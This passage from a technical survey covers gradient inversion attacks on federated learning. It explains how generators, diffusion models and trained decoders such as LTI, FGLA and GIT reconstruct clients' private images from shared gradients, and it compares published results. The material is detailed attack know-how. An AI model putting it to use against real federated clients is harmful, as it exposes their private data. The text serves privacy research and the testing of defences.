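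Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL) adjusts only the latent code. The preferred optimiser, CMA-ES, draws codes from a Gaussian distribution, measures the gradient mismatch for each, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones, without using derivatives. CMA-ES worked better than Adam with BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator, where Adam recovered little beyond the class label. Adam was slightly better on aligned faces with a smaller generator.

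For the face test, Li and colleagues trained a generator on 162,000 images from a collection of celebrity portraits and attacked other images from the same collection, one at a time, through an untrained ResNet. With 90 percent of the gradient pruned, GGL scored 11.1 decibels, and the best of four pixel-based attacks scored 5.3. The reconstructions showed the person's gender, hair, skin colour and head position, but not the exact face. When the client only limited the gradient's length, Inverting Gradients scored 12.7 decibels and GGL scored 11.2, because cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's length.

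GGL's lead may not come entirely from the generator, because GGL applied the defence to its own trial gradients and its rivals did not. When later researchers gave every attack this correction, GGL led Inverting Gradients by 2.9 decibels on pruned gradients from face images, compared with 7.3 in the original test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different face datasets and image sizes.

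A latent code also cannot represent content that was rare in the generator's training data. GGL recovered the dog but not the person from a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog with a person. Even among images the generator can produce, the one with the best-fitting gradient was not always the most similar to the original.

### Searching the generator's intermediate layers

GGL keeps the generator fixed, and GIAS adjusts a full copy of it for every image. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a compromise. A generator builds an image through a chain of layers, and the latent code is only the input to the first. After finding a good code, the attacker computes the first layer's output and adjusts it directly, then passes the result through the next layer, adjusts that layer's output, and so on. Each stage can produce images that the previous one could not. To keep the images realistic,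 the attacker limits how far each output may move from its starting values. The attacker then returns the image with the smallest gradient mismatch across all stages.

Searching beyond a certain layer made the images less like the originals, even though the mismatch kept falling. Fang and colleagues therefore used separate images to choose the layer at which to stop. They chose the ninth of twelve layers for BigGAN and the fourth of seven for StyleGAN2, which they used for faces.

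They compared the attacks on every thousandth image of two validation sets, at 64 by 64 pixels, with one image per gradient. The attacked model was again an untrained ResNet. They ran each attack four times and kept the result with the smallest mismatch.

| Attack | ImageNet, PSNR | ImageNet, LPIPS | Faces, PSNR | Faces, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | 17.1 | 0.308 | 15.4 | 0.417 |
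| GGL | 13.4 | 0.368 | 15.1 | 0.201 |
| GIAS | 17.5 | 0.254 | 20.2 | 0.127 |
| GIFD | 20.1 | 0.156 | 21.3 | 0.102 |

The generator helped more with faces, which vary less than ImageNet photographs and are easier to model. On ImageNet, searching the code alone was worse than searching pixels.

Fang and colleagues also used the ImageNet generator to attack cartoons and paintings of guitars, elephants and horses, with 15 pictures in each style. On cartoons, GIFD scored 22.8 decibels, GIAS 19.0 and the pixel search 15.9. On paintings, GIFD again scored highest at 19.3, but GIAS (17.3) fell below the pixel search (18.3). Fang and colleagues conclude that the generator's training data need not match the client's. Bouros and Liavas object that GIFD still needs a generator that is useful for the client's kind of data. Their reading fits the test better, because the pictures differed from the training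 data in style but showed similar subjects. A generator of everyday photographs may not help with hospital scans.

### An untrained network as the prior

In the GIAS experiments, adjusting the weights of an untrained generator gave a lower pixel error than adjusting the code of a trained one. Also in 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning*, built an attack on this effect. Their CI-Net is a convolutional network with random initial weights θ and a fixed random input z₀. The attacker adjusts all the weights until the output fits:

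minimise over θ the mismatch D(∇L(G_θ(z₀)), g)

The attack needs no auxiliary data. Zhang and colleagues also add no penalty, because a term such as total variation can give a false image a better total score than the true one. They make CI-Net larger than the attacked model so that it can represent the true images. Although a large enough network can produce almost anything, which could bring the ambiguity back, convolutional networks tend to fit the regular structure of natural images before they fit noise. In one test, the same network recovered four photographs almost perfectly but failed on four images of random noise.

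In the main experiment, on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 photographs, CI-Net scored 31.4 decibels and GIAS scored 11.1. Each batch contained about 393,000 unknown pixel values, and the attacked ResNet's gradient had about 11 million entries, one per weight, so GIAS's failure does not show that the gradient lacked the information. On 24 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 4.7 million unknowns, CI-Net's score fell to 19.6 decibels.

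Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU functions with sigmoids, as in DLG, so these scores may not hold for an ordinary ResNet.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) describes an attack that fine-tunes such a model until the gradient of its output points in the same direction as the client's. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, leave the model unchanged and steer it instead. At each step, the attacker does the following:

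1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
2. Run the shared model on this estimate and compare its gradient with the client's.
3. Work out which change to the noisy image would reduce the mismatch fastest.
4. Take the next denoising step partly in that direction and partly at random. The best results came from giving the guided direction a weight of 0.2.

One pass through the denoising steps thus replaces the usual long search, although the attacker still compares gradients at every step. Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on faces and attacked one image of 256 by 256 pixels at a time. They recovered other faces at 41.1 decibels and ImageNet photographs at 27.4 from the gradients of a small convolutional network. With an 18-layer ResNet, the scores were only 10.8 and 13.5, so a strong prior did not make up for a gradient that was hard to invert. Scores of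 up to 45 decibels on fully connected networks are less informative, because simple division can already recover images from their gradients.

It is unclear how much better this is than using a GAN. Meng and colleagues report much better results than older attacks when testing on faces and the small network. But the comparison is not like-for-like. The PSNR values they give for five of the older attacks match, to four decimals, those Fang and colleagues had reported for ImageNet photographs and a ResNet, except that the values for GIAS and GGL are swapped.

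Diffusion models can also offset some of the noise a client adds. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructed image at first approached the original, then drifted towards a distorted image that fitted the noisy gradient better. They report the best score reached during reconstruction, which was 15.0 decibels for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A real attacker would have to guess when to stop because they wouldn't have the original for comparison.

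*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) applies a diffusion model after the search. The attacker first runs an existing attack on its own photographs, then trains the model to turn each flawed reconstruction back into the original. Carletti and colleagues made about 106,000 pairs of reconstructions and originals with an attack that statistically separates the mixed inputs of a fully connected layer. They combined the diffusion model with a simpler convolutional denoiser. On batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, this raised PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 decibels but worsened LPIPS from 0.48 to 0.54.

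Carletti and colleagues consider LPIPS misleading here and prefer DreamSim, which gives more weight to pose and shape. The DreamSim distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. But some of the added detail may come from the denoiser's training photographs, because nothing checks whether the cleaned image still fits the gradient. Like a learned decoder, GUIDE is trained by the attacker on examples made with the shared model. However, its input is a rough reconstruction, so the attacker must still run a search for each new gradient. That search can be shorter. Stopping after 4,000 of 25,000 iterations and then denoising gave better PSNR and DreamSim scores than the full search alone.

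## Learned decoders, networks trained to undo the gradient

Unlike GUIDE, a learned decoder needs no search. The attacker computes gradients on its own data with the shared model, then trains a network to reconstruct inputs from their gradients.

Wu and colleagues proposed the standard learned decoder, Learning to Invert (LTI). Chen and Liu (2025) credit it in *Gradient Inversion Transcript* as the first attack to use a trained network to map gradients directly to data. LTI assumes an honest-but-curious server that has suitable auxiliary data and knows both the shared model's current weights and the clients' defence.

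### Making the defence part of the training data

The case for decoders rests mainly on how they handle defences. In gradient matching, the attacker needs an objective that compares the trial gradient with an altered one, and each defence calls for a different comparison. To give their gradient-matching baselines a fair chance, Wu and colleagues had to design several:

- **Signs of a single gradient.** The received entries are all 1 or −1, and no real gradient looks like that. The new objective penalises a trial entry only if its sign is wrong, and more heavily the larger the entry is.
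- **Signs averaged over a batch.** The attacker sees the average of several signs and cannot tell which image contributed which. It would have to take signs of its own trial gradients, but the sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so its slope gives the search no direction. Wu and colleagues replaced it with tanh, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1.
- **Pruned gradients.** Comparing all entries would push the trial gradient towards zero in places where the true gradient was not zero. The new objective compares only the entries that survived.

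A decoder needs none of this. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of B inputs from the auxiliary data.
2. Compute each input's gradient with the shared model.
3. Apply the clients' defence to each gradient and add up the results.
4. Adjust the decoder so that its output for this sum comes closer to the batch.

If T is the defence, F the decoder and φ the decoder's weights, the attacker solves

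minimise over φ the average of loss(F_φ(T(∇L(x₁)) + … + T(∇L(x_B))), {x₁, …, x_B})

A new defence changes only step 3. The attacker must be able to run T but does not have to invert or differentiate it, because training adjusts the decoder's weights and never the inputs. For the same reason, the attacker needs only ordinary gradients of the shared model, not the second derivatives that made ReLU awkward for DLG.

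The attacker handles random noise the same way, adding fresh noise of the same strength to every training example so the decoder learns to rely on patterns that survive it. Chen and Liu found that decoders depend mainly on gradient entries with large absolute values, which moderate noise changes relatively little.

A more general version of this argument follows from Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*. They treat a defence as a probability distribution p(g | x), which gives the chance of receiving the gradient g if the client holds the input x. Together with p(x), the plausibility of each input, it determines the best possible attack. If the attacker wants the single most probable input, it should maximise

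log p(g | x) + log p(x)

Existing gradient-matching attacks are versions of this formula with particular assumptions about the two terms. DLG's squared distance is the right comparison if the client adds Gaussian noise, and DLG has no penalty, which amounts to treating all images as equally plausible. Inverting Gradients uses total variation as an approximation to log p(x). An attacker who matches gradients has to write down both terms, and a poor choice can weaken the attack. In one of Wu and colleagues' language experiments, a matching attack recovered more text from the signs of a gradient than from the full gradient, because the objective for signs happened to work better. To train a decoder, the attacker needs only samples from the two distributions, which it gets by drawing auxiliary data and running the defence.

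Attackers can also adapt gradient matching to a defence if they work out how. Balunović and colleagues designed separate attacks on three defences. One defence, Soteria, distorts the gradient of a single layer, so they dropped that layer and matched the rest. None of the three defences protected the data from these attacks early in training. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that researchers should test a defence against attacks built for it. It also means that a decoder's advantage is partly convenience, since the same general method works for each new defence.

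It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence. Balunović and colleagues also assume this, and describe the alternative as security through obscurity. A server can often infer the defence from the gradients it receives, as GGL does, though the strength of added noise is harder to estimate. The attacker does not always need to know the weights. Chen and Liu consider an attacker who feeds its own data to one compromised client and collects the resulting gradients, which gives it pairs of data and gradients to train on.

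Only the auxiliary data limits the number of training pairs. Wu and colleagues used 50,000 photographs, which give 50,000 pairs when each gradient comes from one image and about 260 quadrillion when each comes from a batch of four. Each new draw of noise also makes a new pair. However, all the pairs are computed with one set of weights, and the server changes the weights after each round of training.

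### The network and its training

The decoder in LTI is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. For images, it has three layers of weights and 3,000 or 10,000 numbers in each hidden layer, depending on available memory. It takes the gradient as one long list and returns 3,072 pixel values for each image in the batch.

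Wu and colleagues trained the decoder on the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and attacked gradients from the test photographs. They minimized the mean squared error between the decoder's output and the true pixels. They made 200 passes over this auxiliary data using Adam, with 256 examples per step, and cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 after 150 passes. The number of examples per step is unrelated to the batch size B, which was one or four.

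This design has no image-specific components, such as a smoothness penalty or a pretrained generator, so the decoder learns everything about photographs from the auxiliary data. The design also doesn't reflect the structure of the attacked network. An MLP has no built-in information about which gradient entries come from the same layer or filter, and would learn equally well if someone shuffled every gradient's entries in the same way before training. Chen and Liu object that this ignores how a gradient arises from its input, and build their own decoder around the attacked network's layers.

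### Recovering a batch in any order

A combined gradient does not depend on the order of the inputs, but a decoder has to list its estimates in some order. Suppose a batch contains the numbers 1 and 4, and the decoder returns 3.8 and 1.1. Both estimates are good, but comparing them with the inputs in the order given produces a squared error of 2.8² + 2.9² = 16.25. Swapping the estimates reduces the error to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

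LTI uses the smallest error over all possible orders:

loss = minimum over orders π of the sum of ‖x̂ᵢ − x_π(i)‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the decoder's i-th estimate, and π(i) is the true input assigned to it. Without this minimum, the decoder would learn to return 2.5 twice, which always gives an error of 4.5. Returning 1 and 4 in a random order gives an error of 0 half the time and 18 the other half, which averages 9.

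A batch of four has only 24 possible orders, so an attacker can try them all. Trying every order soon becomes impossible for larger batches, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment in time proportional to the cube of the batch size (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019, *Deep Set Prediction Networks*).

The loss solves only part of the problem, because the network must still assign each item to a numbered output. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett give the example of a network that outputs the colours of two objects. If the objects are blue and red, it may put blue on output 1 and red on output 2. If they are blue and green, it can keep blue on output 1 and put green on output 2. But if they are red and green, both colours would normally go on output 2, so one has to move to output 1. Somewhere between these cases, a small change in the objects must cause a sudden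 jump in the outputs, and MLPs learn such jumps poorly. Wu and colleagues did not test image batches larger than four. They expect larger batches to need a more complex decoder, and suggest that better architectures and losses may help.

### Shrinking the gradient by hashing

The decoder's first layer needs one weight for every combination of a gradient entry and a hidden number, so its size grows with the attacked model. Wu and colleagues therefore shrink the gradient with feature hashing. They assign each gradient entry at random to one of k bins and add up the entries in each bin. The assignment stays the same for all gradients. Suppose a gradient has six entries, (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1), and there are three bins:

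| Bin | Positions | Entries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.3 and −0.5 | −0.2 |

The projected gradient is (0.6, 0, −0.2). The two entries in bin 2 cancel, so the decoder cannot distinguish them from two zeros or from −50 and 50. Raising one entry in a bin and lowering another in the same bin by the same amount never changes the projected gradient.

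This operation is the same as multiplying the gradient by a matrix with k rows and one column per gradient entry, where each column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The attacker only needs to store a bin number for each entry, not the full matrix. Because the projection is linear, projecting a sum gives the same result as summing the projections. An attacker can therefore project the gradient of each auxiliary image once and build any number of batches by adding the projected gradients.

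Wu and colleagues used hashing for three of the four models they attacked. LeNet and ResNet20 are the two image classifiers. BERT is a widely used language model, and they trained all of it except the layer that represents individual words. The first-layer sizes below assume 3,000 hidden units for the image decoders and 600 for text, the number Wu and colleagues used.

| Attacked model | Gradient entries | Entries after hashing | First-layer weights without hashing | First-layer weights with hashing |
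|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 15,000 | not hashed | 45 million | not hashed |
| ResNet20 | 270,000 | 135,000 (50%) | 810 million | 405 million |
| Three-layer language model | 1.1 million | 110,000 (10%) | 660 million | 66 million |
| BERT | 86 million | 860,000 (1%) | 51.6 billion | 516 million |

Hashing makes a decoder for BERT feasible. Without it, the decoder's first layer alone would take up more than 200 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Even with hashing, the decoder for ResNet20 has about 1,500 times as many weights as ResNet20 itself.

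### What the projection keeps and loses

Random projections approximately preserve distances. If two inputs produce clearly different gradients, their projected gradients will almost always differ by about as much, so a decoder can still tell them apart. The number of bins needed depends on how much error is acceptable and how often the error may exceed that limit, not on the length of the original gradient. This is why a gradient as long as BERT's can shrink a hundredfold.

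The guarantees apply to a slightly different version of hashing. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, multiply each entry by a random sign, 1 or −1, before adding it to its bin. The products of different entries in the same bin then average to zero, so the squared length of the result equals the original on average. In the six-entry example, the original squared length is 0.56. Averaged over all random assignments to three bins, the signed version also gives 0.56, while the plain sums that Wu and colleagues describe give 0.43. The shortfall arises because there are so few bins. Without signs, the average squared length falls short by at most a fraction 1/k, where k is the number of bins, which is negligible with 135,000 bins.

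Individual results vary around the average, but by Weinberger and colleagues' variance formula, the typical error in a squared distance is at most √(2/k) of its size, or about 0.4 percent for ResNet20 and 0.15 percent for BERT. They applied hashing to spam filtering for 433,167 users, and hashing 40 million different words into about 4 million bins did not visibly harm a filter shared by all users. But an email contains only a few of those words, so most bins stay empty, while an undefended gradient can fill every bin.

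Hashing is least reliable when a few large entries dominate, because one collision between them can double the squared length or wipe it out. According to *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021), the hardest vectors have a few equal entries and zeros elsewhere. Freksen, Kamma and Larsen (2018), in *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick*, worked out exactly how much concentration signed hashing tolerates. They also showed that with at least 2/(ε²δ) bins, any vector keeps its squared length to within a fraction ε, except with probability δ, however concentrated it is. For 135,000 bins and an error of 10 percent, the probability of failure is about 0.0015, so concentrated gradients are not a serious problem at the sizes Wu and colleagues used.

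A ResNet20 gradient pruned at a rate of 0.99, for example, keeps 2,700 entries. If these entries were scattered over 135,000 bins, about 27 pairs would collide, so the decoder would receive nearly all the surviving values intact. But each bin is assigned about two positions, and the decoder cannot determine with certainty which one a value came from.

The projection makes noise more harmful. Each of BERT's bins adds up about 100 entries, so it also adds up about 100 independent noise values, and their sum has about ten times the standard deviation of a single value. The distance between two gradients stays about the same, so telling them apart is about as hard as it would be with ten times the noise and no projection. For ResNet20, with two entries per bin, the factor is about 1.4.

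Hashing also destroys structure that other attacks use. An attacker can no longer recover a layer's input by dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient, because hashing adds each to unrelated entries. The preserved distances show that the information is still present, but a network may not be able to extract it easily. Wu and colleagues suggest that a dimensionality reduction designed for the attacked model's architecture might work better.

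### The average of all inputs that fit

If several inputs could have produced the same gradient, no decoder can tell which of them the client holds. What it returns then depends on its training loss. Let x be the unknown input and a the decoder's answer. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(x − a)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − a)²

The variance of x does not depend on the answer a, and the other part of the expected squared error is zero when a equals the mean of x, so the mean is the best answer. For an image, this holds for each pixel separately. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise2Noise* that a network trained on squared error can, in theory, minimize that error by solving this problem separately for each thing it receives. An ideal decoder therefore returns the average of all inputs consistent with the gradient, weighted by how common each is in the auxiliary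 data.

In the one-weight model from earlier, a gradient of 4 could come from 2 or −2. If both are equally common, the decoder returns 0, which is never right and always has a squared error of 4. Gradient matching from a random starting point ends at 2 or −2. It is right half the time, with a squared error of 0, and wrong half the time, with a squared error of 16, so its expected squared error is 8.

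The factor of two holds in general. If an attack picks one of the possible inputs at random, according to their probabilities, its answer varies as much as the true input does and independently of it. The two variances add, so the expected squared error is twice what it would be if the attack returned the average of the possible inputs.

The decoder's answer moves towards whichever input is more common. The table also shows an attacker who always picks the more probable input.

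| Share of clients with 2 | Decoder's answer | Decoder's expected error | Picking the more probable input: expected error | Picking the more probable input: how often right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.44 | 1.6 | 90% |

The decoder has the lowest expected squared error in every row, but it never returns the client's actual input. If the gradient also includes a bias entry, only one input fits, so the average is that input and an ideal decoder returns exactly 2. It also cannot get stuck at −1.71, as the search did, because it does not move step by step from a starting point.

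In Balunović and colleagues' analysis, gradient matching is meant to find the most probable input. They show that choosing this input is the best strategy for an attacker who counts only exact recoveries. If near misses also count, the best choice is the point with the most probability within the allowed distance of it.

The most probable input can be misleading too. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to pictures of handwritten digits from a collection in which one picture in eleven was blank. They estimated each original in two ways, as the average of the possible pictures and as the most probable one. The averages were blurred digits. The most probable pictures were sharp, but more of them came out blank as the noise increased, because all blank pictures are identical and a blank is therefore far more probable than any particular drawing of a digit.

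### Blur and the choice of score

The average of many possible photographs looks blurred. Suppose a gradient fits two images that differ only in the position of a white stripe. One has a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, and the other has 0, 1, 1, 0. Their average is 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, with grey where the two images differ. Fine texture disappears first because its position is the hardest to determine, while large areas of even colour survive. Methods for sharpening photographs have long had the same problem, which *Deblurring via Stochastic Refinement* (2021) describes as "regression to the mean".

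Mean squared error therefore favours decoders, which are trained to minimise it, over attacks that produce one sharp image, and the advantage becomes large when little information is available. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a plain grey image would have a mean squared error of 0.083, and an unrelated image from the same distribution would have 0.167. In Wu and colleagues' tests on ResNet20 with defences, the matching attacks had errors of about 0.10 to 0.27, so a plain grey image might have scored better. LTI's errors were at most 0.039, well below the grey image's, so it was recovering more than overall brightness.

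Other scores can reverse the ranking, even PSNR, which is a logarithmic rescaling of squared error. Suppose a search recovers half the images almost perfectly, with a squared error of 0.0001, and fails on the rest, with an error of 0.08, while a decoder has an error of 0.02 on every image. The decoder has the lower mean squared error (0.02 against 0.04), but the search has the higher mean PSNR (25.5 decibels against 17). The search is also the greater threat to the clients whose images it recovers.

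Published results show some signs of this effect. On combined gradients from four images and an undefended ResNet20, LTI had less than half the squared error of GIAS, but GIAS had the better LPIPS score (0.586 against 0.628) in Wu and colleagues' supplementary results. When Chen and Liu compared LTI with Inverting Gradients on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, LTI again had less than half the squared error and a worse LPIPS score (0.440 against 0.249). But LTI was ahead on both measures when Wu and colleagues attacked single images through ResNet20.

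The kind of error depends on the loss. Lehtinen and colleagues note that a network trained on absolute error learns the median instead of the mean. In the one-weight example where 2 is three times as common as −2, the median is 2, so the decoder would return a possible input. For text, Wu and colleagues trained the decoder to give a probability for every word at each position, which avoids averaging words. But choosing the most probable word at each position can still combine words from different sentences. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" fit equally well, the result may be "New Angeles".

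An attacker could also train a network to produce one plausible image at random instead of the average, but this doubles the squared error. Blau and Michaeli prove that, for any measure of the difference from the original, a method close to the limit of what is possible can make its images more realistic only by making them less accurate.

A real decoder may blur details even when the gradient determines them, because its training data and network are limited. On single images and undefended LeNet gradients, GIAS had only a quarter of LTI's squared error, so the gradient contained much of what LTI missed there. Whatever causes the blur, a difference between the estimate's gradient and the shared gradient can show that the estimate is wrong. In the one-weight example, the decoder's answer of 0 produces a gradient of 0, while the shared gradient is 4.

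## Decoders built around the structure of the attacked network

LTI's perceptron does not use information about how the attacked network computes its gradients. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, works from the last layer to the first and uses each layer's result to compute the next. Chen and Liu therefore built a decoder with the layers of the attacked network in reverse order. An earlier attack, FGLA, uses algebra to separate the images in a batch and trains a network only to turn the result into pictures.

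### Separating the batch before decoding

Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients*, designed FGLA for image classifiers that end in a single fully connected layer. The convolutional layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class. The attack has three steps:

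1. Before any gradient arrives, run auxiliary images through the shared model without its last layer, and train a generator to turn the resulting features back into the images. The training loss is the mean squared error.
2. When a gradient arrives, recover each image's features from the last layer's weight and bias gradients.
3. Run the generator on each list of features.

Because this generator works on features extracted from the client's gradient, FGLA is a learned decoder.

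Step 2 relies on the fact that dividing a linear layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers the layer's input. In a batch, the last layer's gradient for each class mixes the features of all the images, but unevenly. As in iDLG, an image's error signal at a class is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. In an untrained model with 1,000 classes, this is about −0.999 at the correct class and 0.001 at every other class. The gradient for an image's own class therefore consists mainly of that image's features, plus a small share from each of the other images.

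FGLA estimates the others' share from classes that do not occur in the batch. The gradient for an absent class contains only small shares, one from each of the B images. FGLA averages the gradients of all absent classes and multiplies the result by (B − 1)/B, because only B − 1 other images contribute to the unwanted part. It then subtracts this offset before dividing:

features ≈ (weight gradient of the class − weight offset) / (bias gradient of the class − bias offset)

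Suppose a model with ten classes gives each class a probability of 0.1, and a batch holds two images of different classes whose features are (4, 0) and (0, 2). The attacker wants the features of the first image.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image's class, as received | (−1.8, 0.1) | −0.4 | (4.5, −0.25) |
| An absent class | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (2, 1) |
| Offset, half of the absent class | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | |
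| First image's class minus the offset | (−1.9, 0.05) | −0.45 | (4.22, −0.11) |

The correction brings the estimate closer to (4, 0), but not exactly to it. If the model gives every class the same probability p, the remaining error is p/(1 − p) times the difference between the image's features and the batch average. The error is a ninth of that difference with ten classes and about a thousandth with 1,000 classes.

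This error does not grow with the batch, so FGLA can handle 256 images at once. Without the correction, a batch of 256 and 1,000 classes would give 1.34 times the image's own features minus 0.34 times the average of the others. LTI has to learn the separation, and Wu and colleagues tested it on batches of at most four images. FGLA's generator decodes one image at a time whatever the batch size, and the label shows which features belong together, so its training needs no search over possible orders. Training uses only forward passes through the shared model, not its gradients. The attack is a subtraction, a division and one pass through the generator, which together take a few milliseconds.

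FGLA tolerates heavy pruning because it needs only a small part of the gradient. A 50-layer ResNet for 1,000 classes has about 25.6 million weights, but its last layer receives only 2,048 features, so the attacker needs 2,049 gradient entries per image, including the one for the bias. If the client keeps the largest 1 percent of all entries, the remaining 256,000 could include complete sets for about 125 images. Missing entries also do limited damage because, within one class, each weight gradient is roughly the error signal times a feature, so pruning removes the entries for the smallest features first. FGLA then treats those features as zero, which is close to their true value.

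### What the separation requires

The attacker needs the labels to know which classes to read, and can usually infer them from the gradient, as GradInversion does. The division also requires a last layer with a bias.

Repeated labels are harder to handle because two images of the same class contribute to the same part of the gradient. If their error signals are equal, the division returns the average of their features, and the generator produces the same blended picture twice. The method also needs at least one absent class to estimate the offset. The table shows what to expect from a batch of 256 images if all classes are equally common.

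| Classes in the model | Images that share their label with no other | Classes absent from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 198 | 774 |
| 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

FGLA is thus well suited to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but not to large batches from CIFAR-10. It would fail at almost any batch size against a hospital classifier that distinguishes two diagnoses. Features can also be separated with independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of the mixed signals that are statistically independent. Guo and colleagues list an attack that recovers features this way and uses them to guide a gradient-matching search.

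Guo and colleagues group FGLA and LTI together as trained inversion models and report that such models perform worse with larger batches and repeated labels. But they tested only LTI. For FGLA, the algebra suggests that batch size matters mainly because larger batches contain more repeated labels.

Even a perfect separation leaves much of the image undetermined. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 values, and the 50-layer ResNet reduces it to 2,048 features. Different photographs can have nearly the same features, so the generator's pictures are blurred for the same reason as LTI's. The gradients of the convolutional layers contain more detail, but FGLA does not use them.

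### Running backpropagation in reverse

Chen and Liu's decoder, Gradient Inversion Transcript (GIT), uses the gradients of several layers. They assume the attacker knows the shared model's architecture but not its current weights or the clients' labels. The attacker gets training pairs by injecting data into one compromised client. All clients in a round start from the same weights, so the attacker can also apply a decoder trained on one client's gradients to another's.

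An honest-but-curious server already has the model's weights, and ordinary clients receive them too. The assumption that the weights are unknown therefore fits an attacker who can feed data to a client and observe gradients but cannot read the model.

GIT's design follows from the equations of backpropagation. Let hᵢ₋₁ be the input to layer i, Wᵢ the layer's weights and δᵢ the list of its neurons' error signals. For a single example, every entry of the weight gradient is an error signal times an input entry:

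∇Wᵢ = δᵢ hᵢ₋₁ᵀ

To solve this for the input, the attacker multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of δᵢ, a substitute for division that works on lists and matrices. For a single list it is δᵢ⁺ = δᵢᵀ/‖δᵢ‖². Since δᵢ⁺δᵢ = 1, the result is

hᵢ₋₁ᵀ = δᵢ⁺ ∇Wᵢ

This combines the estimates from all neurons and gives more weight to those with larger error signals. The recovered input is also the output of the layer before, whose error signals follow from backpropagation:

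δᵢ₋₁ = (Wᵢᵀ δᵢ) ⊙ σ′(zᵢ₋₁)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. With ReLU, the slope is 1 where hᵢ₋₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker can determine it from the values just recovered. Repeating the two steps back to the first layer recovers that layer's input, which is the client's data.

The recursion has to start with the last layer's error signals. If that layer has a bias, its bias gradient gives them directly. Without a bias, the weight gradient gives the error signals only up to a common factor, and the decoder has to learn that factor from its training pairs.

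In a small example, a network has two layers of two neurons each, and a client's input is (2, 1). The first layer's neurons have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they output 3 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The last layer's neurons have the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and the error signals 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Last layer | First layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error signals | 0.5 and −0.5, from the bias gradient | 0.5 · (1, 0) − 0.5 · (−1, 2) = (1, −1) |
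| Weight gradients received | (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) and (−2, −1) |
| Gradients times error signals, added up | (1.5, 0.5) | (4, 2) |
| Sum of squared error signals | 0.5 | 2 |
| Recovered input to the layer | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |

If the attacker believes the last weight is 1 instead of 2, the first layer's error signals are (1, −0.5) and the recovered input is (2.4, 1.2). The recovered input still has the right proportions, because every gradient in a fully connected first layer is a multiple of the single input. With several inputs or a convolution, errors in the weights would distort the content as well as the scale.

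*Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that needs no training if the weights are known and the network is fully connected. The attack first recovers the label and the last layer's features, then applies the same relations backwards through the network. Unlike R-GAP, it does not need to solve for a layer's output before the activation function, so ReLU causes no difficulty. It also works with smoothed labels, where training assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes. A learned decoder is useful when the weights are unknown or the equations do not determine the answer.

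The equations are often not enough to recover the inputs when the network uses convolutions or the gradient comes from a batch. In a fully connected layer, the summed gradient for B inputs is EXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of E are their error signals. The pseudo-inverse of E recovers X only if the columns of E are linearly independent, which requires at least B neurons. The attacker also needs to know each column of E, but the last layer's bias gradient gives only their sum.

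A convolutional layer gives only one gradient equation per weight, so many solutions can remain, as in the second network that Chen and Campbell attacked. R-GAP also uses equations from the layer's outputs. The convolutional attack in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* relies more on the gradient equations and does not reconstruct those outputs, which helps when the activation function cannot be inverted. A trained decoder can learn which of the remaining solutions resemble the auxiliary data.

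### Exact, coarse and modular versions

The exact version of GIT uses the recursion as its decoder, with trainable matrices in place of the unknown weights. Training adjusts these matrices until the recursion recovers the injected data from their gradients, so the attacker is in effect estimating the shared model's weights. This decoder needs no more trainable matrices than the attacked network has, whereas LTI's decoders are much larger than the networks they attack.

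However, the exact formula is fragile because it divides by the squared length of the error signals, which approaches zero when the model classifies an example confidently and correctly. A small mistake in the estimated signals can then cause a large mistake in the recovered input, which the recursion passes on to every earlier layer.

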